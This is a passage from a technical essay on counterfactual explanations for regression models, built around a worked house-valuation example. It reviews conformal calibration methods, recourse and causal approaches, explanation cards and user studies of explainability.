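The owner can also enter 400 as a threshold, and the program then explains the probability that the price is at or below it. This suits his question better than the standard version, which doesn't let him specify a foil. The altered houses with 120, 130 and 155 m² have roughly a 52%, 67% and 97% chance of selling for more than 400, or 72% on average. The real house has about a 17% chance. The program can therefore give the rule that a floor area of at most 110 m² lowers the chance of selling for more than 400 by about 55 percentage points.

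The probability also needs an interval, which Löfström and colleagues get from a second round of calibration called Venn-Abers. They split the held-out houses in half and use the errors from the first half to build the predictive distribution. For each house in the second half, the program calculates the probability of a price up to 400 and records whether the actual price was 400 or less. It then fits a rising step function that converts the calculated probabilities into observed frequencies.

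The program fits this function twice, once as if the owner's house had sold for 400 or less and once as if it had sold for more. One of the two assumptions must be true, so one of the two resulting probabilities is properly calibrated. If they are p₁ = 85% and p₀ = 75%, the program combines them into

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁) = 0.85 / 1.10 = 77%,

and reports 75% to 85% as the interval. Unlike the price intervals, these can vary in width from feature to feature even without an estimate of difficulty.

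### How steady the explanations are

Löfström and colleagues tested the method on ten houses from the California data, with 500 held-out cases for calibration and prices rescaled from 0 to 1. They compared it with SHAP and with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around the case. When they ran the standard version 100 times on the same model with different random seeds, the weight of the most important feature never changed. The threshold version was less stable because a small change in the prediction can greatly change the probability when the price is close to the threshold.

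They then trained a new model on a new sample for each of the 100 runs. The square root of the average variance shows how much the most important weight typically moved:

| | Typical variation, as a share of the price range |
|---|---|
| The predictions themselves | 1% |
| SHAP | 1% |
| LIME | 3% |
| Calibrated Explanations, counterfactual rules | 5% |
| Calibrated Explanations, factual rules | 9% |

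The method did clearly worse than both rivals on this measure, although the abstract calls it robust. Some of the difference is probably due to scale, because comparing with houses beyond a threshold tends to give larger numbers than comparing with the average. The threshold may also move from one sample to the next. Löfström and colleagues reply that their explanations include intervals that show how uncertain each weight is. But in the standard version, those intervals measure the spread of sale prices around one model's predictions, not how much a weight would change if the company refitted its model.

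The experiment used a single dataset, involved no users, and measured only steadiness and speed, not how often the intervals contained the actual price. The theory covers this for the real houses, but only an experiment could show it for the altered ones.

A later variant changes the held-out cases once, in advance, instead of changing each new case. Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that this is about 100 times faster on average for classifiers. For ordinary regression, however, the relative sizes of the weights are the same for every case, so each owner would get the same ranking of features. The variant produces no alternative rules, and they consider it clearly useful only for thresholds.

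### Searching for an answer that is safe as well as close

The nearest counterfactual for the owner's house is a floor area of 120 m², where the model predicts a price of exactly 400. Based on the 19 errors from before, a house with that prediction has only a 50% to 55% chance of selling for more than 400. For a 90% chance, the model has to predict 480, so that the price is still 400 with the second-lowest error, −80. That requires a floor area of 146.7 m², so the extension must be almost 47 m² instead of 20 m².

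If the owner had asked for a price between 390 and 410, no house would qualify, because the 90% interval is 185 wide and the target range is only 20. Asking how to get the model's output into a narrow range can be sensible even when the model is far too inaccurate for anyone to be confident that the actual outcome will fall within it.

The 90% in this calculation may also not hold for an input found by a search program, a problem that Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) identify for classifiers in *CONFEX*. The guarantee applies to cases that arise in the same way as the held-out ones, but the program picks its input deliberately and may pick one in a region with hardly any data. For example, the data may include no sales of houses with 147 m² and one bathroom, in which case the model's errors on ordinary houses are of little use for estimating its error on these.

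Conformal classifiers output a set of classes that contains the true one with a stated probability. CONFEX looks for the nearest input whose set contains only the desired class. To deal with the weak point, it judges each candidate by the held-out cases within a certain distance. It gives each of these k cases a weight of 1/(k + 1) and reserves the remaining 1/(k + 1) for the candidate itself, which it treats as if its error were infinite. For 90% confidence, the known cases must make up at least 90% of the total:

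k / (k + 1) ≥ 0.9, so k ≥ 9.

If a candidate has fewer than nine neighbours, the set includes every class and the search rejects the candidate. The requirement keeps the answers near real data without a separate model of what is realistic.

However, CONFEX guarantees coverage only on average over cases from the neighbourhood of the suggested input. For continuous features, no method can guarantee coverage at every point without assumptions about the data. CONFEX finds the closest input that meets its conditions by mixed-integer programming, an exact search method that works for trees and ReLU networks. Calculating a separate limit for each candidate is slow with many held-out cases, so a faster version divides the inputs into boxes beforehand and stores one limit for each box.

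Bilkhoo and colleagues report that CONFEX gives more plausible and more stable answers than competing methods, but they define and test it only for classifiers. A regression version could require the whole interval around a prediction to lie in the target set. An earlier method by Altmeyer and colleagues, also for classifiers, penalises large prediction sets during the search. This favours confident answers but does not ensure that the final prediction set has only one class.

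### Looking for uncertainty instead of avoiding it

Adams and colleagues use conformal intervals for the opposite purpose. They look for the counterfactual that would teach a particular person most about the model by searching where that person would be least sure of the output. Suppose someone has received several loans of £1,000 and been refused one of £2,000. Another approved application for £1,000 would teach them little, but one for nearly £2,000, with a different purpose or credit rating, would teach them more.

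Adams and colleagues represent what the person knows by training a second model on only the cases the person has seen and the real model's scores for those cases. They call it a somewhat strong assumption that people know these scores. The search then considers only inputs that the real model puts in the other class, and minimises a combination of the distance from the original case and the inverse of the second model's interval width.

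The method is for classifiers with two classes, and it involves regression only in that its intervals are for the probability of a class. Bilkhoo and colleagues point out that the resulting counterfactuals have no formal conformal guarantee. Adams and colleagues tested the method without human participants, by adding the counterfactuals to the second model's data and measuring whether its predictions improved. They used an artificial dataset and fraud-detection data. The idea would suit the owner, whose expectation of 400 came from his own rough model of prices, but it wouldn't show anyone how accurate the company's model is.

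### A distribution over changed houses

The generalised-Bayes approach has been tried on regression, but its probabilities have a different meaning. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* gives each changed input x′ a probability proportional to

exp(−η · loss(f(x′), y*) − d(x, x′)),

where the loss measures how far the output is from the target y*. The exponent is Wachter's objective with a minus sign and with η in place of λ.

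Suppose only the floor area of the owner's house may change, by a m². With squared loss and a distance of a²/800, the distribution is a bell curve. If η is 0.005, its centre is an extension of 19.5 m² and its standard deviation is 3.3 m². If η is 0.0005, the centre is 15.7 m² and the standard deviation is 9.3 m². Neither result depends on the model's accuracy, so both would be the same if its typical error were 5 instead of 50. The spread reflects the user's tolerance for missing the target, and the paper therefore claims no statistical guarantee for the distribution.

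An extended version of the approach includes some uncertainty about the model by combining the distributions for several models that predict about equally well. If a second model also priced the house at 340 but added only 2 per square metre, it would require an extension of 30 m² to reach 400, and the combined distribution would cover extensions around both 20 and 30 m². In the paper's test on searches for *One Piece*, all the candidates drawn for a single model came within about 4 points of the target, on a scale of 100, but only 83% of those drawn for a combination of three models did. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) is stricter, accepting an input only if the desired outcome is probable and the plausible versions of the model largely agree on it.

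The distribution becomes harder to use with more features. In a simulation with ten features, the program's estimate of the most probable candidate missed the target by a squared error of 1.8, while a direct search came within 0.02. A more cautious choice, which limits the worst outcomes, stayed near the target under 97.5% of small random changes, compared with 54% for the direct search. However, it was more than twice as far from the original input.

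The simulation also tested whether the average change in each feature shows how important that feature is. Three of the ten features had no effect on the outcome, yet they changed by 0.77 to 0.81 on average, about as much as six of the seven that did have an effect. The seventh changed by 1.04 on average. The three features with no effect changed because the program generates candidates by varying every feature at random, and a change that doesn't affect the output barely lowers a candidate's probability.

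## What a changed input shows, and whether a person can act on it

Suppose a search has correctly found that the model would give 400 instead of 340 if the house were 120 m² and nothing else changed. The owner may want this counterfactual to understand the 340 or to decide whether to build, but it can be true and still not be enough for either purpose. To understand the model, he needs to know how its output varies with its inputs, and one changed input gives only a single point on that curve. To decide whether to build, he needs to know what would happen if he did, which depends on builders, buyers and any changes the company makes to its model in the meantime.

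### One more point on the curve

White and d’Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, discuss a Mr Jones, whose bank refuses him a loan at an income of $32,000 but would have granted it at $35,000. They think this explains little by the standard of James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. For Woodward, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y needs a generalisation that describes how Y changes with X, and the statement that X has the value x. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, and it must correctly give both y for x and a different value y′ for some other value x′ that an intervention could produce.

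For the house, the formula is the generalisation and the counterfactual is one of its consequences. Someone who has only the consequence doesn't know how much each cause matters, what shape its effect has or how the causes combine. Mr Jones's model might ignore his salary entirely until it reaches $35,000, or it might accept $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. The house has the same problem. Here are three models that all give 340 for the owner's house and 400 for the same house with 120 m²:

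| Model | 110 m², one bathroom | 110 m², two bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 370 | 390 |
| No effect of area until 118 m², then a jump of 60 | 340 | 360 |
| 3 per extra m² with one bathroom, 6 with two | 370 | 420 |

An owner who can afford to add only 10 m² would want to know which of these he is dealing with. He knows slightly more than Mr Jones, who knows only that he would have crossed a threshold, because the two prices show that area adds 3 per square metre on average between 100 and 120 m². Three counterfactuals that each changed a different feature would give him the whole formula if he also knew that the model was linear, but otherwise only three more prices.

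White and d'Avila Garcez recommend reporting an equation together with the counterfactuals, as their method CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression) does. CLEAR replaces some of a case's values with random ones, runs the model on the results and fits a weighted regression to the outputs. It also searches the model for actual counterfactuals, adds them to the regression data and reports the gap between the equation's estimate and the model's output for each one, called the fidelity error. LIME also fits a local equation, but it doesn't look for counterfactuals. In an example with the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, changing one person's record to "married" moved a neural network's probability to 0.57. The equation estimated 0.61, so the fidelity error was 0.04.

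The dependent variable in CLEAR's regression is already a number, so the idea should carry over to prices, where the error is in a unit the owner understands. Suppose the local equation for the example tree gave 340,000 euros at 100 m² and added 1,500 euros for each extra square metre. It would estimate 362,500 euros for 115 m², which is 32,500 euros less than the tree's 395,000. That error is more than half of the gap the owner asked about, which is a good reason to distrust the equation.

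An accurate equation may be too complicated for the people who need it. White and d'Avila Garcez admit that CLEAR's equations can contain interaction terms, exponents and logistic functions, and they suggest that a bank customer might get only a bar chart of the most important features plus some counterfactuals. But a bar chart leaves out the shape of the effects and the interactions, which were the reason for wanting an equation. When the output is a number, a simpler option is to list the model's prices at 100, 110, 120 and 130 m². Anyone who can read a price list can then see how the price changes with area, although the list doesn't show interactions.

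A feature's attribution score doesn't show the effect of changing that feature either. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a case in which a model would predict a lower risk of heart disease if a patient were older, even though the SHAP score for age rises with age among similar patients. A doctor looking at those scores wrongly concludes that the predicted risk would rise. The scores of the other features also depend on age, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes. The doctor's reading is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up separate functions of single features, as the house formula does.

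### Which causes a counterfactual names

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, views counterfactuals more favourably. He also relies on Woodward, but uses Woodward's definition of a cause, which doesn't require a generalisation. One variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while all other variables stay fixed. Baron concludes that counterfactuals always provide genuine causal information in this sense, but don't always provide all of it.

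The "yes" is easy to see when only one feature changes. When several change at once, Baron treats them as a single combined variable, and changing that variable does change the output. This makes the guarantee rather weak. In the earlier example, the model ignored bathrooms, but a generator suggested 120 m² and two bathrooms. The combination of area and bathrooms passes the test. Baron calls a feature part of a cause if it is a cause only in conjunction with others, and by that definition the number of bathrooms counts as part of a cause even though the model ignores it. Halpern and Pearl exclude it by requiring that no smaller set of features would be enough.

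A search that prefers near inputs can leave out causes of the output. With scaled absolute distance, the search for a house priced at 400 changed only the area, although bathrooms and location also affect the price. Baron points out that the omitted cause may be the one that matters. A person who suspects a bank of using race needs to know every cause of its decision before deciding whether a costly challenge is worthwhile, and he can't conclude from a list of the nearest counterfactuals that race played no part.

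A numerical output makes omissions easier to discover. Baron allows the output variable only two values, the actual output and the desired one. The house's location alone is then not a cause of the price being 340 rather than 400, since the model gives at most 380 even at the centre; it is only part of a cause, together with a second bathroom. But the owner can check whether location affects the price by asking for the price of the same house one kilometre nearer the centre, which is 344. A classifier that returns only "below 400" would give the same answer for both locations.

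A counterfactual also leaves open whether its change was necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes changes that are enough to alter a decision from features that had to change for it to be altered. In its example, a program chooses the beach whenever the day is hot and only then, so the temperature has to change for the destination to change. The paper shows that nearly all existing methods return changes that are merely enough. Its theory covers classifiers with finitely many feature values and doesn't transfer well to numbers. As with sufficient sets of features, an output of exactly 340 depends on all three. If the output is "below 400", none of them had to stay as it was, because the output for a house of 101 m² is still below 400.

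### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proposes a general test that addresses these doubts. A person starts with a set of functions that the model might be. Learning the output for one case rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Under this test, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the output alone left possible.

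By this standard, a counterfactual found by an ordinary search is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function or a tree of any depth. Such a model can match the counterfactual and still take any values at any finite number of other inputs, so even a hundred counterfactuals don't help. A counterfactual that is certainly the nearest one is informative, because it shows that no closer input reaches the target. An owner with proof that 20 m² was the smallest sufficient change would know that the model's price for every nearer house is below 400. But most search programs can't provide such a proof.

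The other way, used earlier for the house priced at 412, is to limit how fast the model's output can change and to report its score at the counterfactual. With a limit of 4 per square metre, the owner's price of 340 at 100 m² means that the price at 110 m² is between 300 and 380. If the company tells him that 120 m² would bring the price to 400 or more, the range narrows to 360–380. If it tells him that the price at 120 m² would be 412, the range narrows to 372–380. Reporting the score takes the company no extra work, and leaving it out would be odd for a regression model.

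*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* has a similar result for gradients, which applies directly to regression. The slope of the price at 100 m² is informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, but a limit on its steepness alone is not enough. If the slope is 3 at the owner's house and can change by at most 0.05 with each square metre, then adding 20 m² raises the price by between 50 and 70.

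The test counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. In practice, people reasonably expect a model of house prices to be fairly smooth, so they can probably learn something from a counterfactual. The paper also acknowledges that uninformative explanations can be useful hints when someone is exploring data or debugging code. Its conclusion matters most for a person who is about to spend money based on one counterfactual, because the counterfactual's usefulness depends on the model being fairly smooth, which only the company can check.

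### What people assume when they follow advice

Günther and colleagues describe the assumptions a person makes when acting on a counterfactual. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account learns that she would have received a loan if she had had $14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan works only if an income above the counterfactual's $50,000 doesn't hurt her chances and $14,000 is still enough when she is two years older. She may also assume that a friend in a similar position would need about the same extra $10,000.

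All of this can fail in a complicated model. In a random forest that Günther and colleagues plot, someone who works longer hours than the counterfactual requires loses the favourable decision again, much as the taxi model predicted a longer ride for a shorter distance. With a numerical target, overshooting can be a problem even in a linear model. If the owner needs a valuation between 390 and 410, an extension of 20 m² is right and one of 30 m² is too large. Delay can also change the size needed. If the formula also subtracted 1 for each year of the building's age, an extension that took two years to finish would have to be 20.7 m² instead of 20 m².

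Their remedy is an explanation card, on which the provider states how far the explanation holds. In one example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account with at least 100 marks. According to the card, this advice remains valid with larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependent might change the result. The card also describes the similar applicants who would get the same advice.

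The card is based on a box of inputs, like those FACET calculates, in which the model always gives the desired result. The counterfactual has to lie strictly inside the box. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box is informative in the sense above. The owner's nearest counterfactual doesn't have one because it lies right at the edge of the target set. With 122 m², the price is 406, and the company could promise at least 400 for any area above 121 m² and any distance up to 10.75 km. A card for a regression model could also state how much each deviation lowers the price, so that the owner could work out what a smaller extension would give him.

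A card can still only describe the model. It gives the price the model will predict if the owner's house ends up with certain features, but the owner has to work out which features it will end up with.

### Fifteen square metres instead of twenty

The counterfactual holds the number of bathrooms at one. Suppose that extensions in this town add 0.05 bathrooms per square metre on average. Each added square metre then raises the price by 3 directly and by 20 × 0.05 = 1 through the bathrooms. At 4 per square metre, 15 m² is enough to reach 400, and the 20 m² in the counterfactual would take the price to 420.

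Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue against using counterfactuals as advice with a loan example. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, and the lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But the example assumes that people save 30% of any raise, so a salary of $85,000 brings savings to $28,000, which is enough to qualify (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). By the paper's measure, getting this $10,000 raise takes about half the effort of saving $5,000 directly.

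Side effects can also reduce or cancel the intended change. If a farming team follows a counterfactual and moves its rice paddy uphill, the temperature also falls, and the predicted yield may not change at all. If the owner moved to a bigger house instead of building, and each extra square metre he could afford put the house half a kilometre further out, 20 m² more would raise the price to only 360. He would need 60 m² more, which would put him 40 km from the centre.

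Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual will, in general, reproduce it only if those features don't affect others. They propose searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest input. Their method uses a causal model of the features to calculate all the effects of an action, and then checks the resulting output. The calculation depends on whether the action adds to a feature's usual value or fixes it. A loan from relatives normally adds to what a person saves from their salary, whereas a climate-controlled greenhouse fixes the temperature regardless of altitude.

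In a test on German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man required him to wait six years. The action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 rejected applicants, actions taken from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. They could not have required less, because the search for the easiest action covered all permitted actions, including these. The size of the difference depends on causal equations that the researchers fitted by linear regression, and nobody followed the advice in practice.

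The main difficulty is that hardly anyone has a correct causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and a method that offers it with high probability if one knows at least which features affect which. The owner can hope only for a probability too, because the figure of 0.05 bathrooms is an average and his extension will either include a bathroom or not. If it does, 13.3 m² is enough, and if it doesn't, he needs 20 m². He could ask his builder, who is a better source on this than the data.

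The objection is to reading the counterfactual as a forecast of what building will do. The counterfactual can still be true of the model, and anyone who wants to understand the model needs this kind of fact, with everything else held constant.

### The valuation and the value

Following correct advice about how to change a model's valuation may not change the actual value. Freiesleben (2023), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, also distinguishes a model from the thing it models. In his example, a lower body mass index would have lowered a patient's predicted risk of stroke, but whether losing weight would lower her actual risk depends on her body.

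König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, apply the distinction to advice. If a hospital admits visitors based on their predicted risk of Covid, a visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops. This lowers the predicted risk but doesn't cure the infection, and they call it gaming. Getting vaccinated counts as improvement because it lowers the real risk, and an accurate model will then predict a lower risk too. The causal search that Karimi and colleagues propose doesn't prevent gaming, because it accounts for how features affect one another but not how they affect the real outcome.

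ICR looks for the action that takes the least effort and leads to the desired real outcome with at least a chosen probability. König and colleagues compared it with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse in simulations with 200 people per run. In the three settings where gaming was possible and took little effort, the other methods produced almost no real improvement. For programmers who wanted a job, they recommended only changes to a GitHub profile, such as more commits, while ICR recommended a degree or work experience. ICR's recommendations therefore required more effort. The simulations also assumed correct causal knowledge. To use ICR, the company would need to know what causes the real outcome as well as what causes the features.

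The method is defined for yes-or-no outcomes, but when the outcome is a number, improvement is a matter of degree. Suppose buyers pay 2.2 for each extra square metre, while the model adds 3. A 20 m² extension then raises the valuation by 60 but the actual value by only 44, and the owner would have to build 27.3 m² to raise the value by 60. If he instead fits three cheap bathrooms into 100 m², the valuation also rises by 60, but buyers might pay only 5 for each bathroom, which would raise the value by 15. Both plans bring the valuation to 400, and in both it rises by more than the value does. Reporting the increase in valuation and in value for each plan would therefore help the owner more than labelling it "improvement" or "gaming".

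If he plans to sell, the house's actual value matters. If he only needs a bank to accept the valuation once, the cheap bathrooms may suit him very well, though not the bank. König and colleagues allow that gaming a model may be justified if the model performs a morally questionable task. Someone who wants to contest a prediction also needs explanations that no adviser would offer. If a model rates a person as a high Covid risk because of their country of origin, they can't act on a counterfactual that changes the country, but they can use it as evidence against the prediction.

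### When the model changes first

The owner's extension will take a year or more, and by then the company may have refitted its model. Ferrario and Loi's *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) is named after cases in which someone follows the advice, applies again and gets the same result as before because the model has been retrained. Advice can also fail without new data. In simulations by König and colleagues, advice from counterfactuals or causal recourse often failed to produce the promised result under other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy, while ICR's advice nearly always produced it.

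Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) return to the programmers in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. If many of them use tools that generate daily commits, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, and the next model will give it no weight. A master's degree still teaches people something, however many take the advice. For houses, suppose the model adds 20 per bathroom because houses with several bathrooms tend to be in good condition. If half of the extra bathrooms in next year's data are cheap ones worth 5, the refitted coefficient might be about 12.5, and an owner who added three bathrooms to reach 400 would get a prediction of 377.5.

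König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if knowing that a person acted on a recommendation adds no information about the outcome beyond what the person's new features provide. A properly built extension nearly meets this condition, since a house enlarged to 120 m² on advice is worth about as much as any other 120 m² house. The condition fails when people change features that are only symptoms of the outcome. It can also fail when the recommendation depends on such features, which is why they want advice to concern only causes.

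A company could instead build a model that expects people to respond. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study this for a linear regression in which higher scores are better. Each action changes the features by one set of amounts and the true outcome by another. If the cost of an action grows with its square, c × a²/κ, and the model adds w per unit, the recommended amount is the one that maximises wa − c × a²/κ:

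a = κw / (2c).

The true outcome doesn't appear in this formula, so people will make whatever changes raise the model's prediction, whether or not those changes improve the true outcome. The company can influence them only through w. If κ/(2c) = 0.15, the recommendation is three bathrooms when w is 20 per bathroom, but fewer than two when w is 12.5.

Avasarala and colleagues fit the model, work out how people would respond, and repeat. They prove that this process settles on a model that retraining no longer changes, provided that people don't respond too strongly. In tests on credit data, models that accounted for the causal effects gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect the outcome. But such features can be good predictors before anyone manipulates them, so relying on them less may make the model less accurate.

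Ferrario and Loi consider a more direct solution, suggested earlier by Wachter and colleagues, in which the company contractually promises the better result to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a fixed period. This is ideal for the person concerned, but a bank would have to lend against a valuation of 400 when its current model gives 377.5. König and colleagues also object that a promise that covers gaming the model commits a company to known errors. Ferrario and Loi also propose using all previously issued counterfactuals when retraining the model. If that meant keeping a 120 m² house at 400 in the training data after the market had fallen, other owners would get inflated valuations too. A promise with an expiry date seems better because it limits the inflated valuations to people who received advice.

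### Causes that stay hidden

The discussion so far has assumed that the company is trying to help. Baron imagines a bank that measures distance so that any change of race counts as larger than any change of income or savings. Its counterfactuals are all correct, but race never appears in them. Even with an ordinary measure of distance, the usual rule that advice should mention only things a person can change has the same effect, because it removes race from every list.

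A company can also tamper with the model itself. Günther and colleagues cite 2021 work by Slack and others showing that an adversary can train a model so that its counterfactuals are unstable. Other researchers have found that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

A company can provide some protection by publishing its distance measure before anyone asks for an explanation, and by keeping a separate, unfiltered list of counterfactuals for people who want to contest a result. It is also easier to hold a company to a stated region than to a single point. If a card states an output of at least 400 for every house above 121 m² and within 10.75 km, one such house at 390 proves it wrong, whereas a counterfactual alone commits the company to a single output. The most direct check is to let people choose which feature to change. Because the output is a number, they would see even a small effect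 of race or location, as long as the company answers truthfully and doesn't round the number.

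## What experiments with users found

An owner who reads that a floor area of 120 m² would have brought his valuation to 400 may understand the model better, or may only feel that he does. Researchers need experiments with people to find out which, but few run them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users and about 7% tested the specific properties that the proposed method was supposed to have.

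### Understanding, trust and reliance

An experimenter can measure understanding by describing a new house and asking people what the model will predict, or by asking which features affect its predictions. Asking people whether they understand the model is easier, but it only records their opinion. People can also rate their trust in the model on a questionnaire. The behavioural counterpart of trust is reliance, which is how often people leave a decision to the model or adopt its answer.

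*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation may make someone trust a system more without showing them how it works. Relying on a model helps only if its answer is better than the person's own. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) therefore measures how often people switch to the system's advice after first disagreeing with it, and separately assesses whether their reliance was appropriate. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists only two studies that measured reliance, compared with more than 20 that measured how well people performed with a system.

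### Valuing houses with four kinds of help

The experiment closest to the owner's situation is in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, where Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to value houses with the help of a random forest. The data were 2,000 artificial records based on the Dutch housing market. The forest used ten features and explained 77% of the variance in price.

One group received no explanation and another received SHAP scores. A third received point counterfactuals, each describing a single changed house, and the fourth received interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, like FACET's boxes. Every counterfactual described changes that would lower the model's price by 50,000. Each person had only one of the four conditions, although the abstract calls the design "within-subjects", which would mean that everyone tried all four.

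The tasks came in three blocks:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's price and any explanation. They estimated the true price and then learned what it was.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's price. The answers and the explanation came afterwards.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of these trials, the researchers hid three of the ten features.

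The table shows how much smaller each group's errors were in the first block than those of the group without explanations. Differences are in units of roughly one standard deviation of the transformed errors.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

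Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group. In the second block, no group was significantly better at estimating either the true price or the model's. In the third, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but only when all the features were visible. When some were hidden, every group chose the model more than half the time, and the differences between groups disappeared.

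The experiment is evidence that interval counterfactuals are better than no explanation, but not that they are better than SHAP scores or point counterfactuals. The abstract says the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types", but the paper reports no significant difference between the types. One group can pass the threshold for significance and another narrowly miss it even if they hardly differ. Here, point counterfactuals had three quarters of the effect of interval counterfactuals.

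Röber and colleagues' assumption that the first block measured understanding is also doubtful. Participants could see the model's price, so they could have matched its accuracy by copying it. The interval group may have made smaller errors because they stayed closer to that price. This would fit the second block, where participants had no price to copy and the interval group's advantage disappeared.

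### Whether more reliance is a good result

Participants in this experiment tended to make larger errors when they valued a house themselves than when they used the model's estimate. But the researchers used the same model throughout, so they couldn't test whether people would rely less on a worse one. They acknowledge that testing for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with a model's accuracy, would require varying that accuracy. The interval group relied on the model more but showed no measurable improvement in predicting its output, so there is little reason to think that these participants could tell when to overrule it.

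An earlier experiment with property prices had more worrying results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who built the regression models of New York flats, showed some participants a simple model with all its workings visible. According to *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people found such a model's predictions easier to work out, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely and were worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

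In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and to choose between a higher and a lower insulin dose than usual. A fictitious system gave them advice that was correct in only two thirds of cases. Some participants also got a rule stating when the system would have advised something else. Others got two past cases, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had. Both groups followed the advice significantly more often than people who got no explanation, which is not a benefit when a third of the advice is wrong. Neither group made significantly more correct decisions, although with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

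Explanations don't always make people rely too much on a model. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations improved people's performance, understanding and trust in an optimisation task, with no sign of over-reliance. If the model that values the owner's house is accurate for ordinary houses but not for unusual ones, an explanation that makes him accept every valuation will help him only if his house is ordinary.

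### Why the model was so far off

If the owner's house sells for far more than 340, he may want to know why the model made such a large error rather than an ordinary one. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, developed a method for such questions at Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer whose analysts forecast the sales of its shops. They found that LIME did not help, because it selected nearly the same features for large errors as for other errors. Advertising costs, for example, made up 18.8% of its selections for large errors and 18.7% for the rest.

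Their method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, first defines a large error as one above

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where a quarter of all errors are smaller than Q₁ and a quarter are larger than Q₃. For the 19 house-price errors used earlier to build intervals, Q₁ is 22 and Q₃ is 68, so an error has to exceed 137 to count as large. By this standard, missing a sale price of 400 by 60 is quite normal and needs no special explanation.

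For a forecast with a large error, the program then proceeds as follows:

1. It uses LIME to select the five features that matter most to the forecast.
2. It replaces one of these at a time with random values from that feature's usual range and runs the model on each altered record.
3. It keeps the records for which the new forecast is acceptably close to the shop's actual sales.
4. For each feature, it reports the mean value in these records, plus and minus one standard deviation, and whether forecast sales rise or fall with the feature.

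The result is a set of counterfactual ranges, and the target set is an interval around the actual sales. One shop had spent 18,161 on advertising, but the range for a reasonable forecast was 8,290 to 15,322. The shop's floor area, staff numbers, contract hours and transactions were also above their ranges.

The method is based on the assumption that large errors come from unusual inputs, which is only partly true. All five features were outside their ranges for 48% of the forecasts with large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable ones. If an analyst treated this pattern as a warning sign, about 92% of the warnings would be false alarms, because only 4% of all forecasts had large errors.

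Lucic and colleagues ran a study with 75 people from the retailer and the University of Amsterdam, and showed the explanations to 44 of them. They thought it unreasonable to expect people to predict sales in the millions, so they asked whether a forecast would have a large error. For each of two such questions, 84.1% of answers were correct. A third question asked how the inputs would have to change to give a reasonable forecast, and 75.0% answered it correctly, which brings the average for the three questions to 81.1%.

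This figure has no control group, because the other 31 participants got different questions. Pilot users had found the original questions confusing without the ranges. Guessing would give about 50% on the first two questions, and anyone with the ranges could answer by checking whether the shop's values fell inside them. The 81% therefore shows that most people could read the table, but it is little evidence of whether they understood the model.

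When both groups rated their attitudes, people who had seen the explanations agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why the model made large errors. However, they did not trust it significantly more and were no more willing to support its use. Lucic and colleagues recruited the control group after the other group instead of assigning people at random, although the groups' initial attitudes didn't differ significantly.

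### Feeding aliens

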